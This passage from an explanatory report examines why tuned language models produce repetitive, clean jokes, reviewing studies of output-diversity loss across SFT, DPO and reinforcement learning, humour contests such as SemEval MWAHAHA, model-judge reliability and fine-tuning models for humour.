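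Disagreement about what is funny makes the problem worse. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 37% between trained raters and 23% between raters and researchers, though these figures aren't specific to humour. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* proves that where groups disagree, RLHF and DPO can amplify the majority's preference by several orders of magnitude. If 60% of raters prefer puns and 40% prefer deadpan, a model that initially produced both equally often would produce puns about 98% of the time at a β of 0.1. This would happen even if no rater favoured familiar text or considered deadpan harmful.

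*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the drift penalty only works against this pressure and needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing an answer's reward by how often the model gives that answer, so a joke would earn less the more often the model told it.

### Blandness without safety training

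Even if a developer tuned a model only on comparisons between inoffensive coffee jokes, the theory would still predict a narrower range of jokes, because of typicality bias, small differences in quality or the majority's taste. Repeating the mugging joke is therefore not evidence that a model's safety training has gone too far.

However, safety judgments can act through the same formula without causing any refusals. If raters or a safety score mark a mildly rude joke down by 0.5, a β of 0.1 makes it about 150 times rarer relative to an equally good clean joke. Users would see a model that readily tells jokes but almost never tells a rude one. This would look much like the effect of a majority preference for clean humour.

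Typicality bias is also a poor explanation for why the repeated jokes are so clean. It favours text with a high probability under the base model, and many of the best-known jokes on the web are crude. The prompt could account for some of the difference, since a polite request to an assistant may make clean jokes more likely even in a base model. But if a tuned model constantly tells the scarecrow joke and never tells an equally well-known dirty one, something besides familiarity probably contributes, such as the SFT examples, the raters' taste or the safety data. To isolate the effect of the safety data, researchers would need to tune two copies of the same model on the same preference data, add the safety examples to only one, and compare their jokes on harmless and risky subjects.

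## Comparing models before and after tuning

Researchers could test how tuning affects jokes by giving a base model and its tuned version the same joke prompts, then counting and rating the results. There is little direct evidence of this kind. The most detailed before-and-after studies use stories, poems, summaries and random numbers, and none includes a joke task. Their findings about which stages of training reduce variety may still apply to jokes, if jokes behave enough like other kinds of writing.

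In one of the earlier comparisons, *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) tested a small Llama 2 base model against its chat version. Each model invented 100 customers and wrote their reviews of a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch. The chat model's customers were more alike. It also continued the words "Grace Hopper was" in only a few ways, while the base model's continuations varied more. When Mohammadi steered the chat model away from its usual text, it returned to it.

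Mohammadi suspected that RLHF had made Llama 2's chat version less creative, but that version had also gone through supervised fine-tuning and safety tuning. Comparing the base and chat versions can't show which of these was responsible. The experiments also treated creativity as variety, so they don't show whether the chat model wrote better or worse.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, published in April 2026 by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras of the University of Sheffield, also covers the stages between the base and final models. They tested 13 saved versions of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. One was the base model, three came from successive stages of the reasoning version, Think, and three from successive stages of the chat version, Instruct. The other six, called RL-Zero, had gone straight from base training to reinforcement learning,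 mostly on tasks with checkable answers.

Think and Instruct both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but with different data. Think learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct started from Think's SFT version and trained on another 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources.

The team gave every version 15 tasks, including maths, coding, summaries, contested social questions and fiction, usually with 500 prompts each. They collected 16 answers to each prompt, converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured the average distance between the answers. The table shows how much variety changed at each stage, as a share of the base model's variety. The fiction rows are calculated from the study's scores for each version.

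| Version and tasks | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all 15 tasks | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct, all 15 tasks | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Think, fiction | −56% | −6% | −1% | 37% |
| Instruct, fiction | −49% | −9% | −4% | 37% |

On average, nearly all of Think's loss of variety happened during SFT, while Instruct also lost a lot during DPO. On fiction, most of the loss in both models happened during SFT. This agrees with the Llama 2 paper, which reports that answers to prompts like "Write a poem" stayed about as varied after RLHF as they had been after SFT.

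This comparison may understate the effect of preference tuning, because SFT came first, when there was the most variety to lose. Think had only 38% of its variety left before DPO. Measuring DPO's own effect would require applying it directly to the base model, and none of the 13 versions was trained that way.

The RL-Zero versions, which test the effect of reinforcement learning, kept 93% of the base model's variety on average and nearly all of it on fiction. GPT-4.1-mini, used as a judge, preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, so the training did not improve the fiction. This fits Karpathy's view that reinforcement learning leaves jokes unchanged.

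Karouzos and colleagues also calculated a Vendi score, which estimates how many different answers there effectively are among the 16. The calculation starts with a 16-by-16 grid showing how similar each answer is to every other, where 1 means the same and 0 means unrelated. Dividing the grid by 16 and finding its eigenvalues (numbers that summarise how the answers group together) gives a set of values λ that add up to 1, much like the shares of different jokes in a sample. The score is

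Vendi = exp( −(λ₁ log λ₁ + λ₂ log λ₂ + …) )

Sixteen copies of one story score 1, and 16 unrelated stories score 16. Eight copies each of two unrelated stories score 2. Partly similar stories get intermediate scores. For example, two stories with a similarity of 0.5 give eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, and a score of about 1.75.

On fiction, the base model had a Vendi score of 6.9, and the finished Think and Instruct models both scored about 2.6. Yet GPT-4.1-mini preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The Vendi scores can't be compared with the effective number of 13 for ChatGPT's jokes, because they can't exceed 16 here and they count similar stories as partial repeats.

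A study that measured vocabulary instead of meaning would have reached the opposite conclusion, because the score for varied wording on fiction rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished Think model. The tuned model used many different words to tell similar stories. Part of the increase may come from looping, in which a base model repeats phrases within one text, particularly at low temperatures. A fourth measure, which checks whether sentences in one story contradict those in another, changed much less, so the tuned stories still differed in their details.

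### What the fiction result implies for jokes

If jokes follow the same pattern, tuning makes a typical joke better and the whole set less varied, as in the invented example about dentist jokes. The loss of variety seems likely to carry over to jokes, since SFT and preference tuning reduced variety on nearly every task in the study, but its size could be quite different.

The drop from 6.9 to 2.6 on fiction prompts could understate the effect of tuning on an open request for a joke. A fiction prompt gives the model a premise it has to build on, whereas with "Tell me a joke" it can fall back on the same joke every time. A joke is also short enough to recall whole. ChatGPT could repeat the scarecrow joke word for word 100 times, but a model writing a page of fiction has hundreds of chances to vary the text.

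The Vendi score is less suitable when the jokes are all on a named subject. Software that compares meanings may treat two coffee puns as near-duplicates because they share a topic and many of their words, even if one depends on "mugged" and the other on "depresso". The score would then miss some of the variety that a comic writer cares about. Jentzsch and Kersting's method of grouping answers by their pun takes longer but suits jokes better.

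Variety can also come from mistakes. For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the narrowing remained when they compared only correct answers. On a test of following detailed instructions, 83% remained. On one coding test, less than 10% remained, so most of the base model's extra variety there came from wrong programs. Fiction has no answer key, so nobody can say how many of the 6.9 effective stories were worth reading. Jokes have no answer key either, and one that fails, such as ChatGPT's cookie that goes to the gym "to get a-cookie-dized", would still raise a variety score.

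The 97% win rate is the weakest part of the analogy between fiction and comedy. A story can beat a base model's attempt by answering the prompt, staying coherent and reaching an ending, but a joke that does all of this may still not be funny. The fiction result also doesn't show what happens to insulting or taboo comedy, because avoiding offence weakens a roast but need not weaken a story.

### Original poems and pleasant ones

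West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model with two tuned versions, Meta's own and one called Tulu 3. Each model wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. For each subject, the researchers entered five poems from each model in separate contests for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. Human judges decided the contests by comparing pairs of poems, making 720 comparisons in all.

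| Model | Originality wins | Pleasantness wins | Preference wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta's tuned version | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The base model's style is easy to tell apart from that of Tulu 3, the tuned model. The base model's coffee poem is about adenosine and receptors and ends with a shouted order for the brain to wake up, while Tulu 3's poem describes coffee as "a soothing friend".

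The experiment was small enough that one of the three models would win all four originality contests by chance about 4% of the time. The contests also compared each model's best work, because West and Potts reasoned that people usually judge art that way. The base model's ordinary poems did badly, with a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15. A base model might still suit a comedian willing to discard fourteen bad jokes to find a good one, but someone who asks a chatbot for one joke would probably be better off with the tuned model.

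The same judgments suggest another way preference tuning could make comedy bland. A poem's preference rank correlated with its pleasantness rank at 0.34 and with its originality rank at −0.08. If raters choose between jokes in the same way, a model trained on their choices will learn to write pleasant jokes. A preference for pleasantness differs slightly from typicality bias, since a pleasant joke needn't be familiar, but the two would often favour the same jokes.

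Before the poetry test, West and Potts repeatedly asked the models for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base model slightly favoured 7. The tuned versions gave 7 far more often, and Meta's gave it most of the time. Tuning had exaggerated an existing preference, as the formula for preference training predicts. In Janus's test, by contrast, the favourite number changed from 42 to 97. Of the tuned versions, the one with SFT alone was the least distorted, which suggests that preference tuning added to the effect.

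The result changed when the models produced ten numbers in one answer. The tuned versions then repeated numbers less often than a random process would. Asking for ten jokes at once may also reduce repetition.

### Tuned stories are easier to predict

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) measured how predictable stories became at each stage of training in two older families of seven-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Every version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The base model from the other family then assigned a probability *p* to each token in a story, given the tokens before it. A story's score is the average of −log *p* over its tokens, so a lower score means a more predictable story.

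Zephyr's average score fell from 2.11 to 1.58 at the SFT stage, which means the outside model typically gave the next token about a 12% chance in the base model's stories and about 21% after SFT. The probability rose less for OLMo-2's stories, from about 15% to 18%. In both families, nearly all of the fall in score came at SFT, and the stories became very slightly harder for the outside model to predict after DPO.

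That last result fits poorly with the typicality-bias explanation, under which preference tuning should push a model further towards text that is likely under a base model. It doesn't refute the explanation, because the outside model came from a different family and there were only ten prompts. But together with the Olmo 3 figures for fiction, it suggests that the example answers used in SFT deserve at least as much suspicion as the raters.

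An average like this would measure jokes poorly, because the surprise in the joke about the dentist's crown comes from a change of meaning, not from unusual words. Short texts also distort the score, because the opening tokens are hard to predict when the reading model isn't given the subject. Nik Khah and Bahreini discovered this when a "story" containing only the word "Silence" received an extremely high score. They corrected this by placing the prompt before each story.

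An unpredictable story isn't necessarily a creative one. The researchers raised the temperature of Zephyr's finished model to 1.3 to make its writing less predictable. The resulting story was less predictable than the ordinary one in 19 of 20 pairs, but some of these stories stopped making sense. In one, a river hasn't existed for centuries, yet a character asks how it can be missing from a map. When the two researchers read four of the pairs without knowing which story was which, they judged the ordinary story better and more creative every time. The surprise in a joke has to make sense afterwards, so random surprise would probably help comedy even less.

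### How training data narrows the output

Karouzos and colleagues think that Think narrowed so sharply during SFT because two closely related models had written all of its example answers. The results for Instruct partly support this. Instruct started from Think's narrowed SFT version, and training on more varied sources restored a median of 40% of the lost variety across the tasks. On fiction it restored only about 12%, and by the end of training Instruct was as narrow as Think.

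More varied examples therefore seem to have delayed the narrowing without preventing it. The comparison can't fully isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct's examples also left out the written reasoning that Think produces before an answer. However, that reasoning doesn't seem to cause the narrowing. When the team made Think answer without it, average variety on fiction rose only slightly, from 0.20 to 0.25, compared with 0.54 for the base model.

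Other researchers have blamed different training stages. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, review earlier work, including a study in which variety survived SFT but not DPO. The Olmo 3 results could reconcile these findings, since the same procedure did different amounts of damage depending on the examples used earlier in training.

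*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* traces one stock pattern to particular documents. Olmo 3's post-training data included 78,958 stories, of which only about 3,053, fewer than one in 25, contain any of the 11 unusual words that mark the lighthouse-keeper stories. The name Elias is also uncommon in books and web text. Yet these words and the name appear in Olmo 3's own stories far more often than their share of the training data would suggest.

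The lighthouse keeper shows that a pattern doesn't have to be common in the training text for a model to repeat it often. This may also apply to the scarecrow joke, although the simplest explanation for a stock joke is that it was everywhere in that text. A few thousand jokes in the SFT data might have more influence than millions on the web. Finding the 3,053 stories is weaker evidence than an experiment. If researchers retrained the model without them and Elias disappeared, that would establish the cause.

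Repeated character names also allow a rough comparison with repeated jokes. Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected 44,782 stories from 20 models and calculated the chance that two characters in a model's stories share a name. For ordinary prompts the average was 7.3%, equivalent to drawing from about 14 equally common names. Two of ChatGPT's jokes in 2023 had a 7.7% chance of matching. The closeness of the two figures is a coincidence, but the comparison suggests that models may repeat jokes in the same way they repeat other choices that a request leaves open.

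It is harder to tell from these counts whether the models have lost the missing variety or just don't use it. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* found that every one of its 16 tuned models could rhyme at least 3,794 different words. But the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up between 31% and 50% of all the rhymes in the models' poems, compared with 12% in a collection of published human poetry. The human collection is much smaller, which may account for some of the gap. Even so, the models have rhymes they seldom use, which looks more like suppression than loss. The study didn't include base models, so it can't show whether tuning caused the suppression.

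### Problems with comparing base and tuned models

Base models often don't do what a prompt asks, and this can make them look more varied than they are. Suppose a base model answers "Tell me a joke" 16 times with six different jokes, four pieces of dialogue, three lists and three advertisements. All 16 answers are different, but only six are jokes. A fair test would discard everything that isn't a joke and keep sampling until the base and tuned models had produced the same number of jokes.

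West and Potts similarly sampled until each model had produced 20 poems of the right length. This makes the poems comparable but doesn't show how many failed attempts the base model needed. Counting the failures would show how often someone using a base model would have to discard an answer.

Prompt format can also affect the comparison, because developers train chat models to expect special markers around each message. Karouzos and colleagues cite research finding that these markers alone reduce variety. Nik Khah and Bahreini avoided the problem by giving every version the same prompt without markers. Their tuned models still wrote more predictably than the untuned ones, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

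Sampling temperature also affects the comparison. Karouzos and colleagues sampled all their models at 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. Using one setting isolates the effect of training, but the lower temperature makes the base model's output less varied than usual and perhaps more likely to loop. The study may therefore understate the base model's usual range and the quality of its stories. West and Potts found that the tuned models' bias in the random-number test remained after accounting for differences in temperature.

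Olmo 3's base model had also seen some instruction data already, so part of the narrowing may have happened before the first measurement.

Tuning that teaches a model to write predictably might also teach it to favour predictable writing when it acts as a judge. A win rate such as 97% from a model judge would then partly measure a taste that the judge and the writer share. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this by having every version of OLMo-2 and Zephyr judge pairs of stories from the other family. When they asked which story was better, they estimated that tuning did not increase any judge's preference for the more predictable story by as much as one percentage point. The uncertainty allows for an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most.

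After tuning, Zephyr's judges also gave more weight to length when choosing the better story. Judges from both families were only 50% to 70% accurate at detecting when a story answered a different prompt (guessing would give 50%), so they could reward a polished joke on the wrong subject.

Asking about creativity gave worse results. The researchers paired each story with a copy that had its words in random order. Both base models almost always called the real story more creative. Every tuned judge failed the test, and Zephyr's SFT version chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time. All the judges passed when asked which text was better. These are small models, and GPT-4.1-mini may be more reliable, but a study that asks a model which joke is "more creative" should first check that the model picks a real joke over a scrambled one.

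Human judges can also be swayed by polish, as their preference for pleasant poems shows. But they could answer a separate question about originality, and their answers favoured the base model.

None of these studies separates the effect of safety data from that of the rest of post-training. The Olmo 3 comparison includes no version trained on everything except the safety examples. RL-Zero kept its variety without SFT or DPO, but skipping those stages removes the safety examples along with millions of others. The narrowing is therefore good evidence that post-training as a whole reduces variety, but very weak evidence that safety tuning does.

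*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* suggests a possible link between safety tuning and the stories models tell. Many of the post-training stories deal with potentially unsafe subjects, and the study leaves open whether tuning steers models towards the ones most suitable for work. A model avoiding sex and violence might naturally choose a story about a lighthouse keeper. Likewise, a model avoiding rude jokes might tell the one about the scarecrow who was outstanding in his field, even if its training data contained plenty of rude ones.

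## How funny tuned models are, and whether training on humour helps

The studies that compared models before and after tuning looked at stories, poems and random numbers rather than jokes, so almost all the evidence on how funny models' jokes are comes from models that developers have already tuned. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* that recent studies suggest AI-written jokes can rival human ones under controlled conditions.

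*How Funny Is ChatGPT?* (Gorenz and Schwarz, 2024), an early comparison, used a fixed scale to rate jokes by people and by ChatGPT. According to Tikhonov and Ivanov, Tikhonov and Shtykovskiy had a model brainstorm before writing jokes, and in blind tests published the same year, the results were about as good as human jokes.

These results depend on which human jokes the model's jokes are compared with. Tikhonov and Ivanov point out that the human jokes in such tests have often been edited by a comedian or voted up online, while nobody has filtered the model's. If people had to invent their jokes on the spot, the comparison can instead favour the model, which needn't be very good to match them.

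### A contest with human voters

In 2026, SemEval, a long-running series of language-technology competitions, held its first joke-writing contest, called MWAHAHA, or "Models Write Automatic Humor And Humans Annotate" (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026, *SemEval-2026 Task 1*). The organisers set constraints on the jokes to push models beyond memorised ones, according to SemEval's *MWAHAHA* page.

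Each system received 300 prompts in English, Spanish or Chinese. Nearly all were news headlines, and 25 required the joke to include two particular words. The joke had to refer to the headline without copying it, so a system couldn't use an unrelated stock joke. People then compared jokes in pairs and voted for one.

A table of votes doesn't rank the systems by itself, because some face stronger opponents than others. The usual solution is to give each system a rating *R* and assume that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

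P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, written on the Elo rating scale used in chess. Software looks for the ratings that make the actual votes most likely. If A leads by 50 points, the power of 10 is 10^(−0.125), or about 0.75, so A wins 1 ÷ 1.75 of the time, or 57%. If A leads by 400 points, it wins 91% of the time.

The reward model in preference tuning uses the same formula on a different scale, but rates individual answers instead of whole systems. In both cases, only the differences between ratings matter, so adding 500 points to every system's rating would change nothing. A high rating therefore shows that voters preferred a system's jokes to its rivals', but doesn't show that they found the jokes funny.

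In SemEval-2026 Task 1, the organisers' baseline, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with a single prompt, had the highest English rating of 33 systems, at 1081. *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Šuppa, Ondrejová and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more elaborate system, which scored 1045. It looked up similar jokes in a collection of 98, planned a joke using humour theory, wrote 12 candidates with Claude Sonnet 4.5, criticised them and chose the best. This system came top in Spanish with 1182, ahead of the baseline's 1140, and in Chinese the two were eight points apart.

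The organisers gave systems the same rank when their confidence intervals overlapped, and nine English systems shared first place. Tikhonov and Ivanov's system was one of them, with a rating of 1041 and an interval from 1009 to 1064. Systems that share a rank may still differ in quality. The baseline rated 36 points higher than RAGthoven. If that gap is real, voters would prefer the baseline's joke about 55% of the time, a difference small enough to go undetected easily in a contest of this size.

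Still, more elaborate systems didn't reliably do better. Šuppa and colleagues also tried two versions in which the model could call tools, one of which explored several ideas at once, and judged neither to be better on a sample of 12 prompts. A tuned model with one prompt is hard to beat at this task, at least without retraining. The published ratings only compare systems with each other, so they don't show how any of them would do against a professional comedy writer.

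### When models judge the jokes

Human votes are slow to collect, so many researchers use model judges. Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorRank*, ran a tournament between nine tuned models on the 300 English contest prompts and on 400 more varied ones, including odd facts, everyday complaints and imaginary situations. Nine models make 36 pairs, so the two sets required 25,200 comparisons. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B judged them all, with these results:

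| Model | Contest prompts | Varied prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1308 | 1315 |
| Kimi K2 | 1157 | 1242 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1115 | 1024 |
| HumorGen 7B | 1093 | 1098 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1038 | 1054 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 1015 | 1010 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 977 | 943 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 761 | 792 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 537 | 524 |

GPT-5 won 84% of its comparisons on both sets. The Llama judge ranked its own jokes second from last, so it showed no obvious bias towards them. When a Qwen model judged the same comparisons, it ordered only two of the 36 pairs of models differently on each set (a rank correlation of 0.889).

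In earlier trials, simpler instructions produced unstable rankings, too many ties, or judges that favoured models from their own family. Ajayi and Mitra therefore told the judge to identify the comic devices and faults in each joke while deciding which was funnier.

Two judges can agree with each other without sharing people's taste, so Ajayi and Mitra also asked three people to compare 90 pairs in which both jokes were reasonably funny. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. α was 0.42 among the three people and 0.43 when the Llama judge was added. They concluded that the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

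That may be true, but the score could also mean that the raters agreed no more often than chance. The paper describes calculating α on the names of the winning models. With nine names, the formula assumes that two random answers would differ about eight times in nine. But each pair of jokes offered only two options, so random answers would differ only half the time. If all nine models won equally often, random choices would give an α of 1 − 0.5 ÷ (8/9), or about 0.44.

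HumorGen, the same researchers' project on training a joke-writing model, included a human check in which three students each compared 60 pairs. All three agreed on 31.7% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The Llama judge matched the majority on 35 of the 60 pairs. Ajayi and Mitra describe this as well above chance, but random guessing would do at least that well about one time in eight.

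These pairs were close, and both studies were small, so the results don't show the judge is wrong. People would probably also notice a difference between GPT-5 and Qwen 2.5 7B, which are 770 points apart on the contest prompts. The order in the middle of the table is much less certain.

One entry suggests that the Llama judge's disagreement with people could be large. In the HumorGen ratings, a small model called phi2-Humor came 12th of 15, with an estimated 7% chance of beating Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its developer's name resembles that of SLPG_FJWU_Insa, a team in the SemEval contest whose English entry came within one point of Gemini 2.5 Flash with human voters. The similar names don't establish that the team entered the same model, but if it did, the human voters rated it much more highly than the Llama judge did.

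In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) found larger differences between models and people using *Cards Against Humanity*, a party game in which players complete a sentence with the funniest card in their hand. They took 4,947 rounds from an online version, each with one person's choice from ten cards. They gave each set of cards twice, in a different order each time, to Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.

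The models chose the same card as the person between 13% and 18% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Nobody knows how often a second person would have matched the first, so 18% might be better than it looks. But a simple rule that ignores the sentence and always picks the card with the best record in other games matched the person's choice 19% of the time. The rule had an advantage, because Fettach and colleagues calculated it from 84,110 rounds played on the same site.

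The models agreed with each other much more often, between 21% and 45% of the time depending on the pair. Some of this agreement comes from habits unrelated to humour, such as DeepSeek's tendency to pick the third card in the list and Grok's to pick the last. The models also shared preferences for certain subjects, which were cruder than complaints about bland assistants would suggest. About 31% to 40% of the cards chosen by Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek involved bodily humour, compared with 21% for people. These four models also chose more sexual jokes than people did, while GPT-5.2 chose fewer.

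All five models avoided cards about politics and identity. Identity cards made up 3% to 5% of the models' choices, compared with 10% of people's. Fettach and colleagues think safety tuning may be responsible. That's plausible, since the prompt told the models they could be politically incorrect. Testing this explanation would require giving the same cards to the base models.

This matters for any ranking that relies on model judges, because if chat models have similar tastes, two of them can agree on a ranking that people would disagree with. However, the game only tests choosing jokes, so a model with odd taste in cards could still write a good joke.

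### Training a small model to write jokes

HumorGen is the most detailed experiment here on training a model for humour. Ajayi and Mitra started from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small model. Although they call it "Base Qwen", it had already gone through general post-training, so the experiment shows what humour training adds to a tuned model, but not how general tuning affects jokes.

Two larger models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 2.5 32B, wrote the training jokes. They produced 24 for each of 1,200 prompts, in six comic styles, including those of an anxious overthinker, a cynic and an absurdist. The Llama judge compared and ranked the jokes for each prompt. The small model then learned to imitate the top ten for each prompt, 12,000 jokes in total.

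Ajayi and Mitra tried to improve this model with further training. One version used DPO on 6,000 pairs of jokes, each with one joke from the top five and one from the bottom five. Another used a variant of GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores a group of answers to the same prompt and favours those above the group's average.

The table gives the Llama judge's ratings on 50 contest headlines, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column converts the ratings into the chance of beating the SFT version.

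| Model | Rating | Interval | Chance of beating SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1379 | 1346–1422 | 80% |
| Kimi K2 | 1280 | 1245–1322 | 69% |
| HumorGen, SFT | 1140 | 1108–1173 | – |
| HumorGen, SFT then DPO | 1135 | 1102–1160 | 49% |
| HumorGen, SFT then GRPO | 1090 | 1061–1114 | 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B before humour training | 673 | 643–718 | 6% |

After SFT on jokes, the model would beat its starting version about 94% of the time, and the Llama judge rated its jokes above those of several much larger models. The same judge had picked the training jokes, so part of this gain could come from the model learning that judge's preferences. But a second judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, had no role in choosing the data, and its ratings showed a gap of similar size. On the 400 varied prompts, most of which don't resemble headlines, the gap was also more than 400 points with either judge.

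The SFT run took about seven minutes, while ranking the candidate jokes took about 132 hours on a machine with several H100 chips. Such quick training might mean that the small model could already write better jokes and needed little training to do so. But its examples came from larger and funnier models, so it may have learned something new from them, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

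DPO produced no detectable improvement, apparently because the model learned the particular training pairs without learning anything about funniness that applied to new ones. The loss starts at log 2, or about 0.693, because the model initially treats both jokes in every pair the same as its reference copy does. After training, the loss on the training pairs was 0.512, but the lowest loss on the pairs set aside for evaluation was 0.742, which is worse than the starting value. This DPO run failed, but a better one might still help.

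On the 50 headlines, the GRPO version scored 50 points below SFT, so it would beat SFT about 43% of the time, though their intervals overlap slightly. On the 400 varied prompts, the gap is 57 points and the intervals don't overlap.

The likely cause is an unusual feature of the method. Standard GRPO writes new answers during training and makes the below-average ones less likely. Scoring fresh jokes would have cost too much, so Ajayi and Mitra reused the 24 ranked jokes and had the model imitate all of them, giving each one a weight

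w_i ∝ exp(A_i), where A_i = (r_i − average) / standard deviation

and *r_i* is the joke's rating within its group. The weight gets smaller for bad jokes, but it never becomes negative. A joke one standard deviation below average still has about 37% of the weight of an average one. The SFT version had seen only the top ten jokes for each prompt, while this version went on to imitate the other 14 as well.

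Ajayi and Mitra blame the uneven spread of ratings, in which a few excellent jokes pull up the average. But when they corrected for this by replacing the ratings with evenly spaced ranks, the model got much worse, falling to 955. That result fits the weighting explanation better, because even spacing limits the best joke to about seven times the weight of the worst, so bad jokes count for more.

Two other attempts also backfired. Ajayi and Mitra trained some versions to write their comic reasoning before the joke, and on the contest headlines this lowered the SFT model's rating from 1140 to 1050. The jokes tended to include their own explanations. The researchers also trained the SFT model further on 998 jokes by the stand-up comedian Shaun Eli, and it then rated little better than the original Qwen model.

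They suggest that stand-up material depends on live delivery. That could be part of the reason, but the Llama judge had chosen the earlier training jokes, all written by language models, so it might have liked a human comedian's style less. A human audience would have to compare the two versions to find out.

The judge also ranked puns low. In the ranking of the training data, jokes in the punning style won 35% of their comparisons, compared with 63% for the anxious style. In HumorRank, wordplay was more common in the winning jokes of weak models than in those of strong ones. Benign violation theory predicts that wordplay will survive safety tuning best, and nearly all of ChatGPT's repeated jokes in 2023 were puns. If people also rank puns low, the jokes that are safest for a model to tell are among its least funny.

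### Learning one audience's taste

People have rated New Yorker captions on a far larger scale than any of these jokes. Every week the magazine publishes a cartoon without a caption, receives more than 6,000 suggestions, and lets readers score them as funny, somewhat funny or unfunny. In *Humor in AI* (2024), Jifan Zhang and colleagues assembled 250 million of these ratings for testing or training models that write or judge captions.

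Zhou and colleagues used the ratings to test whether a model could pick the funnier of two captions. They gave it a description of the cartoon and two captions, one that readers had ranked in the top ten and one ranked about 1,000th. A harder version paired captions ranked in the thirties with captions ranked just above 300th. GPT-4o got 67.3% of the easier pairs right, even with worked examples, and barely beat guessing on the harder ones.

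The team first tried to improve GPT-4o's accuracy without changing its weights. They found errors in 23.5% of the cartoon descriptions, which GPT-4o had written. Correcting the errors raised accuracy from 70% to 73% in one test, and adding explanations of each caption by o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, raised it to 76%. Asking GPT-4o to play a lawyer, a literature student or the contest's founder made little difference.

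Then they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions from 279 cartoons and tested it on 100 other cartoons:

| Judge | Easier pairs | Harder pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with prompting | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o after fine-tuning | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Five human experts, average | 78% | 61.6% |
| Best expert, Bob Mankoff | 85.3% | 68% |

Mankoff, a former cartoon editor at the magazine, created the contest. The experts judged only 100 pairs each and saw the cartoons themselves, so the comparison with them is rough. The improvement over the untrained GPT-4o is much clearer. The humour expert who checked o1-preview's explanations had found more than 85% of them good, so models could already explain why a caption was funny. They couldn't predict whether readers would like it, but training on a few thousand examples largely fixed that.

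GPT-4o may have learned the taste of New Yorker readers more than a general sense of humour. Tikhonov and Ivanov tested how well such preferences transfer between audiences. They scored jokes on 17 features, such as dark humour or a clear punchline, and trained simple models to predict which of two jokes people would prefer. A model trained on Reddit votes predicted other Reddit votes with 83% accuracy. Its accuracy was only 52% on judgements by paid assessors and 51% on votes from the researchers' own joke-comparison site, hardly better than guessing. Models trained on those two sources did somewhat better at predicting Reddit votes, with 72% and 61% accuracy.

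A model that chooses well between jokes should also write better ones, because it can produce many and keep the best. Zhou and colleagues propose using their caption judge this way. Tikhonov and Ivanov used preferences from their site to choose among their candidate jokes in the SemEval contest, but in English their system still did no better than a statistical tie with Gemini 2.5 Flash among human voters. This may be partly because the preferences came from a different audience. They had hoped to adjust the selection to the contest's own voters, but the organisers' schedule didn't allow it.

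Chat models normally go through preference tuning in which raters choose the more helpful answer to all kinds of requests, few of which are for jokes. Training on funniness instead teaches the model to give funnier answers.

Training for humour doesn't guarantee better jokes. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on good jokes helped HumorGen greatly, and training on reader votes helped GPT-4o judge captions, but HumorGen's DPO and GRPO runs didn't improve on SFT. GPT-5 and Kimi K2, which are sold as general assistants, also remained well ahead of HumorGen, a small specialist model. Models with general post-training can evidently write jokes that model judges rate highly, but ratings of finished models can't show whether they would be funnier without that training.

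### Why ratings miss repetition

In a tournament, each system usually supplies one joke for each prompt, and the judge sees it beside a joke from another system. Suppose a model tells joke *i* in a share *p_i* of its answers, and that joke beats the opponent's with probability *w_i*. The model's overall chance of winning is

P(win) = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + p₃w₃ + …

If every joke has a 60% chance of winning, the model's overall win rate is 60% whether it can produce one joke or a thousand, so the rating doesn't measure variety.

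When some jokes are better than others, repeating the best one raises a model's rating. For example, a model with three coffee jokes that win 60%, 55% and 50% of the time would win 55% of the time if it told them equally often. Telling only the best one would raise that to 60%, but reduce its effective number of jokes from three to one.

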